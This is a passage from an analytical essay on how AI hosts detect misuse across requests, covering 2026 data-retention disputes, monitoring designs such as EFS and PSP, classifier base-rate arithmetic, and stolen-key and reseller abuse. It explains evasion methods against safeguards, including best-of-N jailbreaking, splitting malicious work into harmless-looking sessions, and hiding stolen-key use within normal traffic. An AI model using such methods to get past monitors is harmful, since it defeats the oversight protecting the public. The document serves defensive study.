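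Much of the proposal is now ordinary practice. Hosts store at least some inputs and outputs, and their classifiers produce the kind of derived data the researchers had in mind. Microsoft looks for recurring behaviour as well as single bad requests. With GPT-5, OpenAI responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organisation's access, usually after seven days. Microsoft typically lets customers explain themselves before acting, except in severe or recurring cases, which fits the view that a pattern is only grounds for suspicion. It is less clear whether hosts compare customers with one another, and Microsoft's description of its algorithms does not cover this.

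The researchers also foresaw two legal obstacles in Europe. A company that knows about illegal content may have to act on it, so it might prefer to "play dumb". A customer's data may also include the faces or health details of people who haven't agreed to this. Data protection law might require their explicit consent, but the company could not find out whom to ask without first processing the data. Hosts now write monitoring into their terms, and AWS makes customers switch it on before they can use certain models. This secures the customer's consent, but not that of the people described in the customer's prompts.

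## Harms visible only across many requests, and how long data is kept

A host that examines requests one at a time can miss a harm even if it has the full text of every request. In GTG-27006, a procurement case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, the requests concerned quotes, tenders and searches for suppliers. Each request was mundane by itself because purchasing departments make similar ones every day. The report also covers weapons projects whose developers spread the work over many sessions.

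A request for a quote shows the host what someone wants to buy. Whether the purchase is harmful may depend on who will receive the goods and what else the buyer is collecting. Those facts may come up in other sessions weeks apart, or never. The host can observe such a harm only if it still has records of the earlier sessions when the later ones arrive. In 2026, AI companies and their business customers argued publicly about how long hosts should keep those records.

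### Patterns across requests

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example from hacking. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security consultant might ask both questions, but a host that has deleted the first conversation cannot review the two together to investigate further.

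Other attacks depend on repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends a model hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of stopping each variation, the chance that at least one of N variations gets through is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. A monitor that compared the attempts could stop the account after the first dozen.

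A stolen API key shows up as a change in how an account is used. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests came from the customer's account, so the host would have needed to know that customer's normal usage to notice anything odd.

Several hosts keep text for 30 days, which is long enough to cover a three-week project but not one spread over months. If a buyer holds ten sessions ten days apart, a host that deletes text after 30 days never has more than three or four of them at once.

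A host could delete the text and keep only notes about it. Some already do, including Anthropic, which keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose text it does not store. Such notes could expose best-of-N jailbreaking, because a hundred warnings on one account are informative even without the prompts. They would probably not expose the procurement case, because if a classifier finds nothing wrong with each of the forty requests for a quote, the notes will contain no warnings.

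### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a host does not keep prompts and outputs once it has answered a request. Hosts offer ZDR to business customers they have approved, but not to users of their consumer chat apps. The host still runs its filters on each request as it arrives and can refuse to answer, but it cannot go back later and review past requests.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic can still store text where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI may keep encrypted working data from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text twice. Both companies also keep account information.

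Banks, hospitals, law firms and other companies with confidentiality duties are the typical users. Many must follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. If an AI company's reviewer reads a flagged prompt containing that material, the review may break those rules. American healthcare organisations need a contract called a business associate agreement before they share patients' data with a supplier.

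According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and update their contracts. Thieves can also steal a stored copy, and courts can demand it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, raised the legal risk for European companies, because American authorities can require American firms to hand over data.

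Hosts have their own reasons to be careful about whom they approve for zero data retention (ZDR). An intermediary with ZDR could pass on requests from strangers, and the host could not examine them afterwards.

### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, which its *Covered Models* defines as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and "create elevated risk if misused". The company added the 5.1 versions to its list on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

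The label's main consequence was that the host would keep all prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, whichever cloud the customer used. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion may become visible only when classifiers can compare many requests. Customers with zero data retention could stay on older models or set up a separate workspace with retention switched on.

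The rule caused the most trouble on Amazon Bedrock, where many companies had chosen to use Claude because Anthropic could not see their text. To use the new models there, customers had to select the provider_data_share setting. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that this setting sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days, with human review. AWS told customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

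Farris argued that this defeated Bedrock's purpose as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. A German user called it a deal-breaker, and someone with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign a business associate agreement. People also criticized the launch because the setting went live in the same minute as the models, so security teams had no time to block it. AWS also logged changes to the setting under a different label from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee switching it on.

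Three days later, on 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. The models later returned, and the argument about retention continued. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted use of the models inside the company. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that retention would be unpopular and might lose it business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

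On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. The company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the system will let it keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), and notes that some recent models have required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text into the customer's own cloud account. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a group of large American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's president, Scott DePasquale, as saying they wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a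 human may look.

Because EFS was not ready, Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR for their own internal business applications. For those customers, it gave up the record it had called essential about three weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the August risk report. Anthropic may have judged that well-known companies were unlikely to be attackers, or feared losing them as customers.

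EFS opened as a public beta in late November, a change that *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November. In early December, a business using Fable had its data retained by default and could avoid this only if Anthropic or its cloud provider found it eligible for EFS or the temporary arrangement. EFS worked with Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet with Microsoft's Foundry. OpenAI had added PSP to its published data rules, also for approved customers.

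### Did Bedrock data leave AWS?

AWS's warning in June and Anthropic's statement to Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS" can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because they describe different periods. Anthropic's statement is on its retention page, which gives 9 June as the policy's start date.

In June, provider_data_share was the only setting the new models accepted. AWS now describes it as a legacy setting that sends nothing to a model's developer. Its replacement, aws_review, keeps both the text and the human review within AWS. Anthropic presumably revised its page to match but kept the original start date.

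AWS does not say when it made the switch, but it must have been after 12 June, when AWS was still describing the old arrangement. AWS's current description mentions Fable 5.2, which was designated on 9 November, so the switch was complete by the time AWS wrote that description, and possibly much earlier. An investigator looking for a Bedrock request from June should therefore ask both companies whether they ever held it. Any text that reached Anthropic before the withdrawal should have been deleted by mid-July, unless Anthropic kept it longer because of a safety flag or a legal duty.

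### How the designs work

Suppose a bank uses Fable through Anthropic with EFS, and someone steals one of its API keys.

1. The thief sends a request under the bank's account. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it, and the model replies if they find nothing wrong.
2. The prompt and reply go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
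3. Anthropic's automated monitoring reads a rolling window of the stored traffic. It looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen a key.
4. If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects the report from its storage or through an API.
5. The team opens the original text in the bank's storage and decides what to do.

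According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the cloud provider runs the monitoring instead on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and all the data stays within its systems. In either case, no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays for the storage.

OpenAI's ZDR with PSP works similarly up to the point where a warning is issued. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer then receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disagrees with the decision can choose to show OpenAI the text.

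This gives OpenAI a reason to act that does not depend on the customer. Anthropic says EFS flags go directly to the customer, but does not say in its announcement whether it receives any part of them. It says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary ZDR. It can also withdraw that arrangement after misuse, so it evidently expects to learn of some problems by other means.

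The table compares these designs with the alternatives as they stood in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Where the text is after the reply | What examines it | Who gets the warning | Who may read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Only where the customer keeps it | Filters, before deletion | Host | Customer |
| Covered Model, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic's storage | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, normally after a flag |
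| Covered Model on Bedrock | AWS's storage | AWS's automated systems | AWS | AWS reviewers |
| EFS, direct from Anthropic | Customer's cloud storage | Anthropic's automated systems | Customer | Customer |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google Cloud | Customer's cloud storage | Cloud provider's automated systems | Customer | Customer |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
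| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Customer, but OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, after a flag | OpenAI's classifiers | OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers |

OpenAI can impose the last two arrangements on a customer that already has ZDR, after notifying it in writing. Private Retention is weak at detecting slow, mundane harms. OpenAI says that it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, but does not say how large the sample is. If it kept a random tenth of unflagged requests, it would keep both parts of a two-request pattern only about 1% of the time.

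Under Safety Retention, human review resumes when OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. By then, the earlier text may exist only in the customer's storage, or nowhere. If the customer is the offender, the written notice would also warn them.

In all of these designs, a machine has to read the text, even if the customer holds the encryption keys. The privacy promise is that no employee can read it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that technology can support such a promise better than policy alone. One method is remote attestation, a cryptographic check that a distant machine is running the software its operator claims. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates.

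OpenAI is going further with Private Inference, which keeps prompts encrypted while the model processes them inside isolated hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of customers began piloting it in November.

### Privacy against detection

A bank has a strong privacy case against retention. Nearly all of its prompts are innocent, and many contain other people's secrets. Its own security team can investigate a stolen key, and may do so better than Anthropic would, because it knows which employees should be working at a given hour and on what. Strict retention requirements could also reduce detection, because a bank that cannot accept them may stay on an older model with zero data retention or run an open-weight model itself. In either case, the developer has nothing to monitor.

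The case is much weaker when the customer might be the offender. If the buyers in a harmful procurement scheme had EFS, the warning and the only copy of the text would both go to the people running the scheme. Both companies try to avoid this by choosing who is eligible, so although these designs rely on encryption for privacy, their safety depends largely on how well the companies vet customers.

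Separate storage also makes some comparisons harder. Anthropic argued for retention on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can spread over several accounts as well as several sessions. A monitor that reads one bank's storage can compare that bank's accounts. To link a thief's activity under keys from two banks, it would have to carry some information from one bank's data to the other's. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether EFS can do this. Neither these designs nor ordinary retention helps if the thief divides the work between Claude and another company's model.

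EFS also removes human readers at the host. Anthropic concedes that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. With EFS, the customer's staff do this review, but only for cases the monitor has already flagged. Without EFS, an investigator at the host can also search old text for something no one had thought to look for. If Anthropic learned how one procurement network worded its requests, its staff could search for the same wording in the text it held from other customers. With EFS, they would have to build the pattern into the monitor and rely on it to find other cases.

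In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says the disagreement is about how much raw content a provider needs beyond the signals it keeps. He thinks this kind of monitoring is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. He also points out that zero data retention (ZDR) moves investigation to the customer. A large bank can probably manage this, but a small app builder with no security team may leave the alerts unread.

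Most of the harms in Anthropic's report would be poor tests of these systems. EFS looks for serious misuse, and Anthropic's examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. The list omits fraud, which Anthropic elsewhere mentions as a common form of abuse. A monitor that performed perfectly on the listed examples might still not flag the dating apps.

### Testing a monitor without human readers

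Anthropic's published cases cannot show whether the new designs catch as much. All the misuse in the September report involved older models outside the Covered Models rule, except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. Fable might have had little misuse because its safeguards worked, because retention deterred people, or because it was available for only part of the period. The report also covers only the misuse Anthropic found, so it does not show what any method misses.

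A fair test would run both methods on the same traffic. Customers who already accept retention could agree to take part. The automated monitor would examine their traffic first, then human investigators would examine it without knowing the monitor's results. The investigators would need to search unflagged traffic as well, to find harms the monitor missed.

Real campaigns are rare, so the testers would also have to plant simulated ones. They could write sets of requests that imitate known operations, including routine-looking ones such as a series of supplier searches, and spread them over two days, three weeks or two months. They should split some sets between accounts at different companies. They would also need similar sets from honest purchasing departments and security consultants to measure false alarms, since a monitor could catch every attack by flagging everyone.

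Showing that a monitor rarely misses attacks takes many planted campaigns. If it catches all n of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate is roughly 3/n. A monitor that catches ten out of ten could therefore still miss more than a quarter of attacks, and it would have to catch 60 out of 60 to bring the limit down to 5%. The testers would also need enough campaigns of each kind, since catching best-of-N jailbreaking is weak evidence that a monitor would catch procurement.

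They should also track what happens after each warning. A monitor could find as many attacks as a human team but lead to fewer being stopped, because a customer ignored a Safety Case or could not understand it without help. The time from the first request to the thief losing access would be a better measure than the number of flags.

Outsiders would have to run or check such a test, since each company has a commercial reason to report that its own design works. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that PSP's technical details were not public at the time of the preview. OpenAI's data rules now refer to a technical white paper, but a white paper alone cannot show how many attacks the monitor misses. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR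 and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If OpenAI gave them access, they could run planted campaigns through PSP and publish which ones the monitor caught and which it missed.

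## Testing whether a signal separates harmful from ordinary use

A monitor that catches almost every attack can still issue mostly false warnings. Harmful accounts are rare on any large service, so even a small error rate among honest customers can produce more false warnings than there are harmful accounts. Before acting on a warning, a company needs to know how likely that warning is to be correct.

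A record helps to find a harm only if it looks different in harmful and in ordinary use. Two rates measure the difference. The detection rate, T, is the share of harmful accounts that a signal flags, and the false positive rate, F, is the share of ordinary accounts that it flags. If p is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are harmful, then the share of flags that are correct is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

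The numerator is the share of all accounts that are harmful and flagged by the signal. The denominator adds the share that are ordinary and flagged by mistake. If T equals F, they cancel and the formula reduces to p, so a flagged account is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. The parcel notice has this problem because the fraudster and the courier submit the same words.

### How often a flag is right

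Suppose a service has one million accounts, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones, so it flags 90 harmful accounts and about 1,000 ordinary ones. Despite the low false positive rate, only about 8% of the flagged accounts are harmful.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the service does with the flags. If an investigator needs ten minutes per flag, checking all 1,090 takes about 180 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. That seems reasonable for finding 90 offenders. Automatic bans would be much harder to defend, since the service would cut off eleven innocent customers for each offender.

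The reliability of a flag depends on the base rate as well as the classifier. If one account in 100 were harmful, about 90% of the accounts the same classifier flagged would be harmful. Investigators can therefore make flags more reliable by starting with a group in which they expect more harm. Anthropic did this when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, some with notable potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. But most were ordinary civilian science, so a link to such an institution would have been poor grounds for a ban by itself.

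A company can estimate F fairly well from the share of all accounts it flags, because nearly all accounts are ordinary. T is harder to estimate, because the company would have to know about the offenders it missed. Checking accounts at random rarely helps. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no offenders, so testers have to plant simulated attacks.

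### Adding a second signal

Suppose the service also runs an account check, which looks at things like the account's age and payment card but not at any text. It flags 80% of harmful accounts and 1% of ordinary ones. Used alone, it would be nearly useless, with 80 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. But if the service applies it only to accounts the classifier has already flagged, it keeps the flags on 72 of the 90 harmful accounts and only 10 of the 1,000 ordinary ones. About 88% of the remaining flags are correct, but the service misses 28 harmful accounts instead of 10.

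This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent within each group, harmful or ordinary, so that a flag from the classifier doesn't change the chance of a flag from the account check. Real signals often break this assumption. Many of the classifier's false flags might fall on security consultants, who routinely write about break-ins. The same consultants might open a new account for each client and connect through servers in other countries, which the account check could also flag.

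The table shows how much this matters. In each row, the account check flags 1% of ordinary accounts overall and keeps 72 offenders. The rows differ only in how many of the classifier's mistakes the account check repeats.

| Share of the classifier's false flags that the account check repeats | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 42% |
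| 30% | 300 | 19% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 7% |

In the last row, the service would have done better without the account check, which removed 18 offenders from the flagged group and no innocent customers. Overlap among offenders matters much less than overlap among innocent customers, because with these detection rates the number of offenders that both signals flag has to be between 70 and 80.

The service should measure the account check's false positive rate on accounts that the classifier has flagged, not on customers in general. Two classifiers that read the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes. A check that uses payment history or a messaging service's delivery log is more likely to misjudge different people, although the consultants show that this isn't guaranteed.

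In one of Anthropic's biology cases, from May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Similar research can contribute to vaccines, and military institutes do plenty of ordinary medicine, but Anthropic says the combination concerned it enough to investigate further despite the block.

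### Summaries and combined records

When the two signals belong to different companies, one company has to send information to the other. For privacy reasons, it will often prefer to send a summary, such as a risk score, instead of the full record. A summary made only from the record cannot carry more information about the harm than the record does, because anyone with the full record could produce the same summary and apply any test to it.

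Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If H is whether the use was harmful, R is the record and S is a summary made from R alone, then I(H; S) ≤ I(H; R), where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The limit applies to every scoring method. If the courier's request and the fraudster's request are identical, any score the host computes from the request will be too.

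A summary can still be useful because a bank can act on a score in a second but has no time to read ten thousand prompts. Combining the summary with the bank's own records may also reveal a harm that neither reveals alone.

Comparing records from two layers could expose the parcel fraud even if each record looks ordinary alone. The fraudster translated the genuine notice and then replaced the payment link with his own. Suppose the courier uses shortened links, so neither link looks more official than the other, and ignore for now the number of messages he sent. The host has the notice with one link, and the messaging service has it with another. If honest couriers rarely change a link after translation, this difference would separate the fraud from genuine notices very well.

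Suppose the host sends the messaging service only the summary "delivery notice, low risk". This describes the request fairly but omits the link, so the service can't make the comparison. A hash of the link would have been enough, and would have disclosed much less than the full text. A company designing a summary needs to find out what the recipient could compare it with. An alert that contains only a category and a severity, like the one OpenAI receives under Private Safety Processing, may be enough to restrict an account but would not support this kind of comparison.

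### Is safety a property of the model?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that training models to refuse dangerous requests, which developers were putting a lot of effort into, could not do much against misuse, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have.

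The main example is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or file. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click. Only the linked web page or attachment is malicious, and the sender never has to show it to the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including those for honest uses such as marketing.

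The essay applies the same reasoning to disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses. They thought AI companies could still notice some misuse. They expected reviewing an account afterwards to be far easier than judging one request at a time, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an analyst may be able to connect them to a real attack.

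Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with several of their points but objected to the general rule. In Cullen's view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and finding the best place takes careful judgement.

The two positions are closer than they look from their titles, since Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed for exceptions. Part of the remaining difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether the model has the information to distinguish harmful from ordinary use, while Cullen asked whether an intervention in the model is worth making. A refusal can be worthwhile even if the model cannot make that distinction, as long as refusing honest people does them little harm.

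Sexual images of children are the clearest exception. Recognising the image is enough to identify the harm, so a classifier's false positives come only from misreading images. Phishing emails are at the other extreme. Among people who want a persuasive email with a link, T and F are about equal, and refusing would inconvenience many honest people.

Intimate images made without the subject's consent are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed them as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They now call such images an excellent example of their rule. In the same footnote, however, they describe refusing all nude images as a worthwhile trade-off that many developers make. This is probably the best evidence for Cullen's position, because refusing is sensible even though the model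 cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones.

The 2024 argument also depended on offenders showing the model very little. That is less true now that people hand whole tasks to agents. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI-driven workflows to register web domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. A model that handles this much of an operation has far more evidence than one that writes a single email.

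Offenders can remove that evidence by splitting up their requests. An Iranian operator in the same report split the work of building fake login pages and other hacking tools into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions.

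Narayanan and Kapoor still favour mainly downstream defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but doubt that it can do more, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spend money on finding security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic biological material. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as one part of a broad portfolio of defences, and called society's resilience the most neglected part. That description leaves more room for work on models than the title of the 2024 essay did, although the essay itself also denied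 that such work was useless.

Other researchers now treat the model as one of several places to intervene. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, covers changes to training alongside monitoring, access control and pre-release tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, argues that controls on training data, the trained model and the surrounding system each fail in characteristic ways when used alone.

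Some of these controls don't need a signal. For example, a developer can keep a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. This can prevent a harm that no layer could observe, but it makes the model less useful to everyone who asks about the subject, including honest users, so T and F in the formula are both close to 100%. *Position* lists such dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, as an open problem.

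### The toxin researchers

Toxins are a good example of dual use. Several countries tried to weaponize botulinum toxin, and doctors now use tiny doses to treat migraines. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to work on toxins and venoms.

One researcher compiled a collection of venom compounds and built software to design new versions. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the collection could also have served as a starting point for harmful substances. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme, also describing the work largely in medical terms. This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to be vague about what some of the substances were. Anthropic does not name the researchers or their countries, and does not assert that they intended harm.

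Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, as its designers intended. They built it to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. The company banned both accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, a rule that applies regardless of the research topic.

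Reading the same text more accurately would probably not have helped much, because the conversations were consistent with drug development and may have been exactly that. The vague progress reports look suspicious, but scientists also withhold details to protect patents or unpublished results, so an investigator would need to know how often honest researchers ask for vague reports. No one can calculate T and F from these cases, because Anthropic does not know whether either project was harmful.

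Even the user may not know that their work serves a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had explained the purpose of the work to a chatbot, the explanation could have been sincere but wrong.

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic first chose to accept many more false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that using a very broad biology classifier avoided delaying the model's general release by weeks or months while the company worked on a better classifier. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which benign uses were exempt, and retrained it. According to Park, writing for the news site Forkast, the update of 7 August 2026 cut by roughly 85% the number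 of harmless biology queries that Fable passed to another model.

An improvement like that is valuable. If the classifier in the worked example cut its false positive rate by 85% without missing more offenders, the share of its flags that are correct would rise from 8% to about 38%. But the new rules mostly separate harmless topics from risky ones. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that Fable still passed work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older Opus 5. Within toxicology, the rules treated someone designing a painkiller the same as someone designing a poison.

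### Verified users

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such technical fields. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It also wants retained data and signals about accounts and institutions. None of the cases tested such a programme, so they are better evidence that text alone is not enough to separate harmful from ordinary use than that verifying users works.

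Verification can help because it adds a fact that is missing from the text of a request. Suppose 1,000 people ask dual-use questions about toxins, and ten of them mean harm. A verification programme admits 900 of the 990 honest people and one of the ten who mean harm. One of the 901 verified users then means harm, compared with nine of the other 99 people, or one in eleven. The questions could be identical in both groups, but the host now has a reason to answer one group and refuse the other. It would still refuse 90 honest people, whom the programme did not admit perhaps because they work alone or in small labs.

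Anthropic and OpenAI are building programmes of this kind. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models will keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries while the company works with the US government on access to its Mythos models for life-science professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions under contract, and takes their biosafety and security controls into account. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research.

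Like any other signal, these checks add information only if they admit harmful and honest scientists at different rates. Both toxin researchers worked on state-supported projects, so a check that verified only that they were real scientists would presumably have admitted them. Facts about an institution's oversight, funding and military links might better separate harmful scientists from honest ones. However, Anthropic's search of state institutions suggests that a rule based on the institution alone would exclude many honest scientists.

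The identity checks in OpenAI's programme for security researchers don't establish whether a user has permission to test a particular system. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and the kind of customer checks that banks use. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says that users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. This permission distinguishes a security tester from an intruder. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to see the tester's contract or ask the system's owner.

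Individual members must also sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a thief with only the password cannot get in. This makes it more likely that the person using the account is the one OpenAI checked, but it does not prevent a verified member from submitting other people's questions.

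## Resellers, stolen keys and self-hosted models: when the record misleads or ends

Even a perfect signal identifies only an account. A host that bans the account, or gives its holder's name to the police, assumes that the holder sent the requests. That assumption is wrong if the requests came from a thief using the account's key or from a stranger who bought access from the holder. When someone runs a model on their own machines, there may be no account.

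An investigator therefore has to ask what connects the account to the person who sent the requests. A payment card shows who pays and an identity check shows who signed up, but neither shows who sent a particular request. The content and timing of the requests may give better clues, such as a language, a project name or a pattern of working hours. The account holder can also say whether it recognises the requests.

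### Stolen keys

An API key works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic says a thief can sell the key, use computing at someone else's expense, and conceal their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

The best example is a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone used Claude against European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. One of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a dark web service where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

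The campaign ran for a month, entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with the owners' own traffic, so an owner's account could contain part of an attack alongside ordinary requests. If the police had asked Anthropic who held one of those accounts, Anthropic would have named a victim of the theft. Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the campaign or whether any owner noticed first.

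The host's best evidence was probably the text of the requests. Requests to break into websites would look wrong coming from a shop's support chatbot, but less odd if the key belonged to a security firm. In either case, the text can show that someone is using the account for an attack, but not whether that person is the owner or a thief.

The owner can often tell the difference without reading any prompts. Suppose the host's usage page shows 9,000 requests for yesterday, but the shop's own software logged only 6,000. Someone else probably sent the other 3,000. The shop can make this comparison if it keeps logs and somebody checks them, but the host can't, because it has only its own count.

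Many owners presumably find out about this kind of theft, commonly called LLMjacking, from the bill instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports Google's figure of more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) covers the same warning.

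Bills of that size are hard to miss, so they may not be typical of the thefts that go unnoticed. A thief who adds $15 a day to a bill that is usually about $400 could stay within its normal variation. With 20 such keys, the thief could do $300 worth of work a day, and a spending limit on each account might never take effect.

Once someone notices the theft, cancelling the key is usually better than banning the account, because the owner's product can keep working with a new key. But this fails if the thief still has access to the owner's systems. Anthropic describes malware that kept collecting new login details after victims had reset the old ones.

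A theft can also involve several providers. Another criminal group stole an AI vendor's keys for more than one provider, then used them to attack the vendor and other targets. Each provider could see only how its own keys were used, but the vendor could have compared the bills from all of them.

### Reseller relays

Some stolen keys end up with reseller relays, intermediaries that pass many customers' requests to a model through accounts held in other names. Much of the demand comes from countries where the developers do not offer their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. The tenants advertise openly, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and forward the requests through accounts registered abroad.

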